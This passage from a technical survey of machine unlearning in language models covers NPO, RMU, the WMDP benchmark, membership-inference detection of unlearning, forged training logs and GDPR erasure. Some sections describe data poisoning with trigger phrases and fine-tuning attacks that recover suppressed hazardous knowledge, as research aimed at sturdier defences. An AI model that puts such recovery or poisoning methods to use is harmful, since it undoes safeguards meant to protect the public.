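| NPO + retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | +105.8% |
| Gradient ascent + KL term | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1% |
| NPO + KL term | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8% |

Plain gradient ascent had the best PrivLeak score, but it destroyed the model. A ruined model assigns about equally low probability to deleted and unseen articles, so the attack cannot distinguish them. A model that produces gibberish can also score well on TOFU's forget quality for the same reason.

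Adding ordinary training on the retain set preserved some of the model's abilities but pushed it far past the retrained model. Its PrivLeak of +108.1% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98, so the attack identifies deleted articles almost as reliably as it did before unlearning. The KL term, which keeps the model close to the original on retained articles, barely changed PrivLeak from its value before unlearning.

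Compared with the retrained model, NPO with retain training forgot too much of the deleted articles' wording and too little of their content. It recited far less of the articles than the retrained model did, and its high loss on them made them easy to identify. Yet it scored 54.6 on questions about them, compared with the retrained model's 33.1. Someone who wanted those articles gone would be left with a model that still supplies much of their content and also reveals that they were deleted.

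A model that recites none of the deleted text may still have forgotten too little rather than too much. In MUSE's second test, on the Harry Potter books, plain gradient ascent and NPO again scored zero on reciting the text and on answering questions about it, but their PrivLeak was about −25%, which indicates too little forgetting.

### How NPO limits gradient ascent

Because gradient ascent has no stopping point, *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed NPO as a simple replacement. NPO adapts direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each answer to be deleted as a rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one.

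Let r be the probability of the deleted answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) writes the loss in a form equivalent to

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive setting that the developer chooses. At the start r is 1. As r approaches zero, so does the loss, and it can't go lower. Differentiating shows that each update equals the gradient ascent update multiplied by

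2r^β / (1 + r^β).

This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, at a rate that depends heavily on β. With the value of 0.1 that MUSE uses, the updates are still 40% of full size when an answer has become a million times less likely, which only requires halving the probability of each of 20 tokens. With the value of 0.9 in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the factor at the same point would be less than 0.001%. As β approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

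NPO is still a suppression method. Its loss is lowest only when the deleted answer has zero probability, and it never pushes that probability back up. In papers on NPO, "reference model" means the original model, and the formula does not use the retrained one.

NPO ends up closer to the retrained model than gradient ascent does on some tests but not others. On TOFU, Cho and colleagues found that it ended up much closer, though still far off. In MUSE's news test it had no clear advantage, as the table shows, but the stopping rule may have hidden a difference. Lee and colleagues stopped training after the first full pass that left the score on retained articles below the retrained model's, and by then both plain methods' scores had already fallen to zero.

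### Detecting that a model has unlearned something

An attacker can sometimes detect unlearning without a candidate record. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell unlearned language models from the originals, using either the text of their answers or the activations just before the final output. The classifiers were over 90% accurate, even on prompts unrelated to the deleted material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

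The traces were strongest in the activations, which outsiders can read only if the developer publishes the weights. Detectors for RMU, the activation-scrambling method, also worked on models they weren't trained on. Chen and colleagues could use a model's outputs on prompts about the deleted subject to identify which material the developer had targeted. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that an attacker may be able to infer what was unlearned even when the model no longer reveals anything about it.

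A treated model can be told apart from the original even by its answers to unrelated prompts, which a small deletion should hardly change. This is stronger evidence of an overshoot than a difference alone, because a retrained model would also differ from the original.

Even a perfect match to the retrained model doesn't protect against an attacker who kept a copy of the original model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts deleted data by comparing a model's output scores from before and after full retraining. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model before the deletion could try this.

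### Collateral damage and requests to forget unknown facts

Pushing too hard on deleted material also damages the rest of the model, and the damage accumulates. In MUSE, performance on retained articles fell further as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. It also fell over four successive deletion requests.

Some of this damage comes from trying to remove knowledge the model never had. A person who asks a company to delete personal details can't see which ones the model learned, so the request may include details it never learned. A model trained without those details would be the same as the original, so any change made to remove them is an overshoot.

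Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested such requests on 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. For each author, the model had learned ten facts and had never seen another five. One deletion request covered five of the learned facts, and a second covered those plus the five unseen ones. Both used gradient ascent. The figures are average probabilities of the correct answers:

| | Requested facts the model had learned | Facts about other authors |
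|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Learned facts only, after 48 steps | 0.327 | 0.669 |
| Learned and unseen facts, after 48 steps | 0.350 | 0.435 |

The two requests removed about the same amount of the targeted knowledge, but including the unseen facts did much more damage to everything else. The paper explains this with gradients, the directions in weight space that raise the loss fastest. Let g_forget be the gradient on the requested facts, g_retain the gradient on the retained ones and η the step size. One small step of gradient ascent then changes the retained loss by approximately

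η × (g_forget · g_retain).

The dot product is large when the two directions overlap. The overlap was small for memorized facts because the update mostly affected what the model had stored about that author. The model had nothing stored about unseen facts, so the update instead weakened its general ability to answer questions of this kind.

NPO's design doesn't prevent this problem. Its ratio r starts at 1 for every answer, known or unknown, so training initially pushes against an unseen fact at full strength. A rule that skips answers whose loss is high enough, like the threshold in SAUL, should do better. *Confess What You Know* proposes questioning the model about the person first, then building the forget set only from claims the model repeats consistently.

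### When overshooting may cost little

The privacy objection applies only when someone has a reason to inspect individual records, and not every use of unlearning gives them one. When language models write code, they sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Attackers can register the invented names and fill the packages with malware. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) used NPO on the tokens of invented names and ordinary training on the valid ones. This cut the rate of invented packages by 88% while scores on standard coding tests held steady.

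Minimizing the behavior is a sensible target in this case. Nobody's privacy suffers if an observer learns that the model is unusually unlikely to suggest a nonexistent package. A retrained reference would also be hard to define, because the invented names come from the model's general tendencies, not from particular documents that developers could leave out of training.

Even for personal data, the practical risk is uncertain. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* notes that researchers test new attacks under different conditions, which can make them look stronger than they are. A company might reasonably worry more about a model that outputs a customer's address than about one whose loss on that address is unusually high.

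Collateral damage remains a problem in either case, and Spracklen and colleagues warn that a method that overshoots can erase neighboring abilities. Developers can look for that damage with ordinary tests of usefulness, without a retrained model. But to find out whether a deleted record stands out, they need to know how the model would have treated it if it had never been in the training data.

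## When the retrained model can still produce the deleted content

A method can match the retrained model perfectly and still fail the person who asked for the deletion, because the retrained model may produce the content they wanted gone. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. A company could remove every copyrighted image of the character from its training data and retrain an image generator from scratch, but the new model might still draw him because the remaining data would include images such as photographs of people in Halloween costumes.

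CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures whose photographers permit reuse under Creative Commons licenses. The dataset has no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but it does have personal photographs of Mickey Mouse from places like Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model can produce a picture that a court might find too similar to the character. CommonCanvas is in effect the retrained model for a deletion request from Disney, so a method that matched it exactly would leave Disney with the same complaint.

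Bogen and colleagues conclude that removal and suppression cannot replace each other. Removal controls which data influence the weights, so the developer has to guess how much to remove to change the outputs. Removing only the copyrighted images of Spiderman is not enough, while removing everything about comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form might work but would ruin much of the model. A model retrained without one patient's records may still infer that patient's illness from the records of similar people if a user supplies the patient's address and other public details.

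Suppression leaves the influence of the data in the weights. It can also require a company to keep the material that someone wants deleted, since a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognize him. For example, when Facebook tried to stop the spread of intimate images posted without consent, it asked the people affected to upload the images so that it could identify copies.

### Retraining without memorized text

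Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often a retrained language model reproduces deleted text. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. They deleted every occurrence of these 50-token passages and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text.

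The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. This deletion had removed only about 0.05% of the training tokens, so the researchers also tried stricter filters. The strictest removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a memorized passage. This lowered the figure to about 1% but also removed 31% of the training data.

Most of the surviving passages were unremarkable. One was a genealogy website's question about the origin and crest of the Irish McSweeney family. The site uses the same wording for other surnames, so a model can learn the template from those pages. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found a near-copy of each. With the strictest filter, more of them were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated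 the experiment with 1,000 passages and another model, also found that much of the memorized text was software licenses and other boilerplate.

The experiment is therefore no evidence that a retrained model could recite a diary entry that appeared only once in its training data. Retraining does not stop a model from reproducing content that exists in many versions, such as famous quotations, popular characters and widely reported news stories.

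A dishonest developer could create such versions on purpose. Liu and colleagues created up to 2,000 copies of a tweet too recent for the models to have seen, replacing about half the tokens in each with random ones. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters completed the original tweet word for word. A search of the training data for long exact matches would find nothing to delete.

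### What must go if "unlearning" means matching

Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may still produce deleted content, but want to define unlearning by comparison with it anyway. They always require a precisely specified forget set and a baseline model retrained without that set. Researchers may measure distance from the baseline in weights or in behavior.

Yoon and colleagues would call gradient ascent and NPO suppression, RMU obfuscation, and training a model to answer "I don't know" refusal. They are concerned that papers often cite deletion laws as their motive but measure success by how rarely the model gives the original answer. Some papers use TOFU without its retrained model. A method can then score well by making the model refuse every question, although the retrained model would have answered some of them.

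Training on a dataset can improve a model well beyond the examples in it. Yoon and colleagues call such an improvement a *derived capability*. If the retrained model would lack that capability, the definition requires the unlearned model to lose it too, however useful it is.

Their main example is a company that trains its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. Suppose this raises the share of new problems that the model solves from 40% to 60%. The other company then demands that the model unlearn the data. If the model refuses the problems in the dataset but still solves 60% of new ones, its developer has kept the benefit of the unauthorized data. The model would match the retrained one if it solved 40% of new problems, and would overshoot if it solved only 10%.

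A suppression target would usually protect the improvement, because the developer would base the minimum acceptable performance on the improved model. Matching is the better target here because the complaint is about an unfair advantage, not the disclosure of any particular text. To check whether the advantage remains, Yoon and colleagues want tests that compare the unlearned model with the reference on new problems. Losing the skill would count as damage on the usual tests of usefulness.

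In data poisoning, the two targets coincide. An attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave, for instance whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The developer wants the misbehavior gone, and a model retrained without the planted examples wouldn't have it. Yoon and colleagues report that existing unlearning methods often fail to remove the effects of poisoning, even when the forget set consists entirely of the poisoned examples.

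### Five objections to the narrow definition

Yoon and colleagues reply to five objections, with mixed success. They deal well with the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a large model. A goal doesn't change because it is hard to reach, and developers can use a substitute reference if they state its limits. The substitute might be a checkpoint from before the data entered training, or a smaller model retrained without it. Developers without a reasonable substitute can describe their work as suppression.

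Another objection is that "unlearning" naturally covers making a model forget anything, including harmful behavior or a famous person. Yoon and colleagues reply that such requests depend on policy choices, whereas a forget set is a definite list of data. "Forget Stephen King", for example, could mean his biography, his novels or discussions of the film adaptations. The reference model is well defined once the list exists, but somebody has to make similar choices to write the list. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures with that person in the background. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the choice of filter alone changed the share of passages that survived from 40% to 1%.

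Some developers may feel that it is enough for a model not to answer. Yoon and colleagues agree that it often is, but warn that suppressed knowledge can come back when a user rephrases the question or fine-tunes the model. That is a good argument against weak suppression, but it doesn't show that matching is better. Someone who fears exposure would want suppression that withstands these attacks, and might be worse off with a retrained model that had learned the same facts from another website. The case against relying on suppression is stronger for derived capabilities, because a model can keep those while refusing every question about the forget set.

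The objection closest to the Spiderman problem is that the retrained model may be the wrong reference. It may produce false details about a person because it lacks the true ones, or produce the true ones because they also appear in its remaining training data. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning removes the influence of particular data but doesn't guarantee that the model will be accurate or withhold the information. If the information also appears in authorized data, they say, the model should be able to use it.

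This defends the definition, but it means that some people who request deletion need something other than unlearning. It also depends on the remaining data being authorized. A near-copy may remain in the training data only because nobody found it, and the person who requested the deletion may object to it as much as to the original.

Finally, researchers could keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier determines what evidence a paper must provide. They give up little by accepting it, because readers can judge a method under any name if its developers state the reference model and report the distance from it.

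### Why one retrained model proves little

In United States copyright law, a defendant can argue that a similar work was created independently. An AI company could therefore retrain its model without an artist's picture and use the new model's similar output as evidence of independent creation. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect", because copies or derivatives of the picture may have remained in the training data.

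The artist could run the opposite test and show that the output changes when the picture is removed from the training data. But retraining may change the output even when nothing is removed. Cho and colleagues' three retrained TOFU models, for example, gave widely differing probabilities. A fair test would compare many models trained with the picture to many trained without it, but retraining a large model even once usually costs too much.

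Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, raise a deeper problem, which is that a model's weights may not reveal whether a particular example was in its training data. Neural networks learn in small steps. Each step uses a batch of b examples and moves the weights according to the average gradient:

new weights = old weights − η × (1/b) × Σ (gradient of the loss on example i),

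where η is the step size. Different batches can have the same average. In a model with a single weight, a batch with gradients of 1, 3 and 8 averages 4, and so does a batch with gradients of 2, 4 and 6. A developer who wants to hide the example with gradient 8 can write the other batch into the training log. An auditor who repeats the step from the log will get the same weights.

Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. If forging works at every training step that used the example, the developer can leave the model unchanged and claim that it is already the retrained one. Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a Lego castle made from bricks that several friends have lent. If two friends lent identical bricks and the one whose brick is in the castle wants it back, the builder can hand over the other friend's unused brick and leave the castle alone.

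Large batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. Let σ² be the total variance of the updates from single examples. The probability that the update from a random batch lies at least a distance r from the mean update is then at most

σ² / (b × r²).

With σ² = 1, r = 0.1 and b = 1,000, at least 90% of batches give an update within 0.1 of the mean, and any two of those updates are within 0.2 of each other. As the batch size grows, the probability of a successful forgery approaches 1 for any fixed tolerance.

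Thudi and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen image, they sampled batches without the image and kept the one that produced weights closest to the originals. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the forged and original weights was about 0.000001.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) examined whether gaps like this could pass for ordinary computing noise. Repeating the same calculation can give slightly different results because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Existing forging methods often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger than this noise, so an auditor who repeats the training steps can detect them. Better forgeries may exist, but a forger needs valid training examples,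 such as images with pixel values between 0 and 255, and Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding exact replacements is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to work as a replacement unless someone has engineered the data.

These results make fraud harder, but an auditor still needs the training log because the final weights aren't enough to settle the matter. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be defined only as a property of the procedure, and that outsiders must be able to check which procedure a company used. The (ε, δ) definition is compatible with this conclusion because it compares how likely two procedures are to produce each possible model. A forged log shows only that a model could have arisen without an example, not that ordinary random training would have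 been likely to produce it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes an audit based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it followed a procedure without revealing its data.

### What the law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have companies erase their personal data, with exceptions such as data kept in the public interest. Researchers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data. Bogen and colleagues call this "still very much up for debate". They add that destroying an entire model over one person's request would be an extreme interpretation, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data.

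The target a developer needs depends on what Article 17 covers. If it covers only stored records, the developer can delete them from the dataset and leave the model as it is. If it also covers the influence of those records on the weights, the developer has to match a model retrained without them. If it covers what a model can reveal about a person, even the retrained model may be unlawful.

In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted suppression in a related case about requests to remove links from Google's search results. Google had to hide the links on the versions of its search engine for member states, but it did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information. Measures that "seriously discourage" users from reaching the links could be enough, even if some users still reached them. Search results differ from model weights, so the ruling doesn't settle how Article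 17 applies to AI.

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026), in *Forget Me Not?*, argue that even a model indistinguishable from a retrained one may fall short of the aims of privacy law. They say leftover patterns may still shape what the model says about a person, who then loses control over how others see them. If the match is exact, those patterns must come from data other than the deleted records. But the person loses control either way. California's privacy regulators similarly treat inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone.

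The right remedy therefore depends on the complaint. If a company used someone's data without consent, removing the data addresses the wrong directly, and it may not matter that the model can still make inferences from data that other people agreed to share. If someone fears that a chatbot will reveal their address, the company has to control the outputs, whatever it does about the training data. Some people will have both complaints and need both remedies.

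*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes a copyright standard that compares a model's outputs with those of a reference model that never had access to the protected work. A model is *near access-free* if, for every prompt, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it is under the reference, where k should be small. With k = 10, a copy that the reference would produce once in a trillion attempts could appear at most about once in a billion. This is a one-sided version of matching, because the copy may be less likely than under the reference. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can meet this standard and still let users copy its training data word for word. The limit applies to each prompt separately and each answer can leak up to k bits, so a user who sends enough prompts can reconstruct the entire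 dataset. Cohen proposes comparing everything a user produces over many prompts with what the same user would produce if the model had been trained without the work or anything derived from it. Users who would be very unlikely to copy the work with that model should also be unlikely to copy it with the real one. Cohen proves that differentially private training provides this protection, but only if the dataset contains at most one item derived from any copyrighted work. Near-copies of the kind that Liu and colleagues found would violate that condition if they came from a copyrighted text.

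## Suppressing hazardous knowledge: WMDP and representation misdirection

A laboratory that wants its model to stop helping with biological weapons usually can't list the documents responsible, whereas someone who wants personal records removed can name them. The model may have learned what it knows from thousands of textbooks and papers, most of them harmless by themselves. Without a definite forget set, the laboratory can't specify a retrained model for the unlearned one to match.

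*Large Language Model Unlearning* explicitly rejects the retrained model as a standard, because retraining is too expensive and the full training data is often inaccessible. The harmful examples may also never have been in the training data, since they come from user reports and safety testing. In that case, retraining without them would produce the same harmful model. The paper instead aims to make a model's answers to harmful prompts as different as possible from the original harmful answers.

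The paper also treats a wrong answer as worse than no answer. It criticizes an earlier method for making a model forget Harry Potter because the treated model might call him an actor, a writer or a director. A model that had never read the books might well make the same kind of guess, so these answers could count as successes if the goal were to match such a model.

### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most widely used test for this kind of unlearning, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. Academics and consultants wrote the questions after working out which steps of an attack an AI could help with. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

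A public test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge, so WMDP's questions cover material that leads up to it, lies close to it or forms one part of it. The developers also removed questions that experts considered too sensitive, including 122 on biology, which they kept as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more sensitive ones. But a high score doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon, since that also requires combining many steps correctly.

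### How representation misdirection works

*Representation Misdirection for Unlearning*, or RMU, is Li and colleagues' method for disrupting a model's activations (the numbers that each layer passes to the next) on hazardous text. The developer chooses one layer and a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed during training. Let h(t) be the activations of token t at that layer in the model being trained, and h₀(t) the activations in the original model. RMU minimizes

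[average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over forget text] + α × [average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain text],

where c sets the length of the target vector and α sets how strongly training protects other knowledge.

Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). Two tokens of hazardous text start with activations (1, −2) and (−3, 1). Their squared distances from the target are 125 and 130, and training pushes both distances toward zero. If it succeeds, both activations end up near (6, 8), so later layers receive nearly the same input for both tokens. The target is also much longer than the original activations, and Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers process such large values poorly. On retain text, a token whose activation moves from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1) adds a penalty of 0.25α.

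The forget text consists of biology papers and GitHub documents about hacking, and the retain text comes from Wikipedia. RMU never trains on the WMDP questions. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better with unrelated retain text, which was less likely to reteach the knowledge it was meant to remove.

Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a stopping point, because both terms of its loss are distances. The retain term keeps the model's activations close to those of the original model. The forget term pulls its activations on hazardous text toward an arbitrary point, unrelated to how a model without the knowledge would process that text.

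### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but left out chemistry because they were unsure the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and MT-Bench tests conversational ability.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
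| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The gradient ascent method from *Large Language Model Unlearning* did far worse on Zephyr-7B. It lowered the biology score only to 59.5%, while MMLU fell to 44.7% and MT-Bench to 1.00.

RMU lowered the overall MMLU score only slightly, but it sharply lowered scores on virology and computer security, which are close to the hazardous knowledge it targets. Scores on college biology and computer science held up. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much, including introductory material that a developer would want to keep.

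Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, measured this kind of damage in a controlled test. They taught a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to delete the occupations of 256 of them. RMU reduced accuracy on the occupations to near chance, but accuracy on majors also fell, from 99% to 19%. Guessing would score 12.5%. Their method, PINT, kept accuracy on majors at 97%. PINT reduces a statistical measure of dependence between the model's final activations and the next token. When the measure is zero, the activations carry no information about that token, but the activations of different tokens can still differ.

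### Output that no untrained model would give

A model that had never read about a particular virus would still write grammatical sentences about it and make plausible guesses, whereas an RMU model may produce gibberish. Li and colleagues used an automated attack to try to make Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions. The original model answered within 50 steps of the attack, while the RMU model was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

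*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests an explanation. If every token of a hazardous text has nearly the same random activations, the later layers receive almost no information about the text, and their scores for possible next tokens become partly random too. In a model never trained on hazardous text, the later layers would receive ordinary activations that lack some facts.

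Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate the difference with a TOFU question about the jobs of an author's parents. The retrained model answers that the father was a doctor and the mother a military officer. If RMU moved all the activations to the same point, the later layers couldn't distinguish the father from the mother, so the model would have to give both the same job or none. PINT's answer, an actor and a professor of literature, is much closer to what a model that had never learned the facts would give.

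The choice of target vector can also change behavior unrelated to the hazardous knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one associated with truthfulness. The treated models then did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. There is no reason to expect that improvement from deleting papers on pathogens from the training data.

When the goal is suppression, a model that answers hazardous questions with gibberish hasn't failed, since gibberish can't help anyone make a weapon and nobody's privacy is at stake. Worse answers to harmless questions matter more, because students and medical researchers also ask about viruses.

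### What score should a developer aim for?

Shkabrii and colleagues aim for the retrained model's score on TOFU and MUSE, but on WMDP they aim for 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Other researchers treat lower WMDP scores as better. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, presents its method's lower score than RMU on WMDP as an advantage.

Zero is a poor target because a score far below chance, like the 4% in the invented test, can be a sign that the model can still identify the right answers. A lower-is-better ranking would still place that model above one that scores at chance.

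Chance accuracy, 25%, is a more sensible target and requires no reference model, but it is probably too low for WMDP because many of the questions, by design, cover material next to the dangerous knowledge. Reaching it may require removing some ordinary biology too.

The proper matching target would be the score of a model trained on data without the dangerous material, but getting that score requires another full training run. Without such a version of Zephyr-7B, nobody can say whether RMU's 31.2% on biology is too high, too low or about right.

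A developer worried about misuse can reasonably treat chance as a rough guide and ignore differences of a few points. It matters far more whether the score stays low when someone tries to raise it.

### Evidence that the knowledge is still there

Li and colleagues say that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to read the correct answers from the treated models' activations, and the probes scored only slightly above chance, which suggests removal. But a probe can't detect knowledge that remains in the weights and doesn't reach the activations. In a later study, Li and several coauthors elicited hazardous information from RMU models with hand-written prompts.

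Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that fine-tuning on harmless related text can bring suppressed answers back. In one WMDP example, GPT-4 rated the original model's answer 8 and the treated model's garbled answer 1. After the treated model was fine-tuned on public medical articles, its answer scored 8 again. Their main WMDP tests used models treated with gradient ascent and similar methods, not RMU.

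They found the same effect with novels. A model trained to forget Harry Potter answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After fine-tuning on passages that never mention Hermione Granger, it gave her name. Recovery worked over 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning.

Fine-tuning on related text might uncover facts a model already had, but it might also teach the model new facts or help it guess them. To distinguish recovery from learning or guessing, Deeb and Roger (2024) used facts that can't be worked out from each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* After unlearning all the facts, they fine-tuned the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. Any large recovery on the rest must come from information that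 was still in the weights.

Their definition of removal brings back a counterfactual. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the final weights should not be predictably different from those of a model whose training data had given the year as 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights after. Removal then means that

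I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no help in predicting the other. This is a kind of matching target, but developers can look for violations without building a retrained model.

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mainly with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured

recovery rate = treated model's accuracy after fine-tuning / original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

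For facts from the main training run, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%, counting only settings that reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returns because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of 52.8%. After subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing, the model would have recovered about 79% of its original advantage over guessing.

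The results differed for randomly generated birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%, but RMU's stayed high. As a control, they gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2%. Facts from fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from the main training run, so success on benchmarks like TOFU, which add their facts by fine-tuning, may not carry over to hazardous knowledge.

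### More durable methods

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied why suppressed knowledge comes back so easily. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only a little along most others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the high-variance directions, and that relearning quickly reverses those changes. In a simplified model, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a direction with variance σ² is approximately

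1 − exp(−kσ²n),

where n is the number of relearning steps and k is a constant. If kσ²n is 3, relearning reverses 95% of the change. Along a direction with one hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

Their method, MCU, therefore removes the high-variance directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with CIR, a 2025 method that removes such directions from the weight updates. They ran tests with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains parts of the network so that their outputs on hazardous text differ from the original ones. The table shows results under Deeb and Roger's test for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

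| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | not applicable | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Relearning almost completely reversed RMU's drop in score, whereas the best combination's score rose by less than six points. With MLP Breaking, most of the improvement came from CIR. With RMU, CIR alone lowered the score after relearning from 54.6% to 50.5%, MCU alone lowered it only to 53.9%, and the two together lowered it to 43.3%.

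A final score of 31.6% could be close to complete removal. Deeb and Roger's untaught model scored almost the same on birthdays, but those questions were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. Comparing against a control model without the cybersecurity knowledge would be a better test. Resistance to one form of relearning also doesn't guarantee resistance to others. Deeb and Roger recovered the missing accuracy from a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, once they had tried a wide enough range of training settings.

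PINT also works on a much larger model with 70 billion parameters, where it lowered the cybersecurity score from 53.0% to 27.6% while MMLU fell by only 0.2 points. On TOFU, linear probes recovered fewer deleted tokens from the activations of PINT models than from those of models treated with any other method tested. This is limited evidence that the knowledge was removed, because probes also found little in RMU models whose knowledge later returned.

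### When hiding the knowledge may be enough

Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for companies that keep their weights private and let customers use a model only through an interface, so customers can't fine-tune the weights themselves. Some companies do offer fine-tuning as a service, which Hu and colleagues point out could bring suppressed knowledge back. Li and colleagues reply that the company can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before it makes the model available. They therefore don't try to defend against fine-tuning done after unlearning.

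Deeb and Roger agree that safety doesn't strictly require removing information. A model that never reveals a dangerous fact, whatever anyone asks it, is as safe to talk to as one that doesn't contain it. But they worry that developers can't try every prompt and tend to overestimate how well a model resists untested ones. Removing the information leaves a margin for that error.

Suppression also lets a company give different users different models. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the treated model and giving approved virologists and security professionals the original, after checking who they are. This would reduce the harm to legitimate research, but it requires the company to keep a model that still has the dangerous knowledge. A company that had to delete someone's personal data couldn't use this arrangement.

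The defense doesn't extend to models with published weights, because anyone can fine-tune those and the developer can't apply unlearning again. Li and colleagues say that unlearning could still make such models less dangerous as released, but acknowledge that it doesn't prevent relearning. For an open model, the score after relearning is a better guide to the risk than the score at release.

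## A model trained to copy an ignorant model, and what it still knew

RMU pulls activations toward an arbitrary point, so its poor showing under relearning might only mean that it had the wrong target. A developer could hope for more from training a model directly on the outputs of one that never had the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tried this with models small enough to train from scratch. They call the model without the knowledge the *oracle*, and it serves as the reference that the treated model should match. (Their own "reference model" is the original, which has the knowledge.)

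### Two copies of the same oracle

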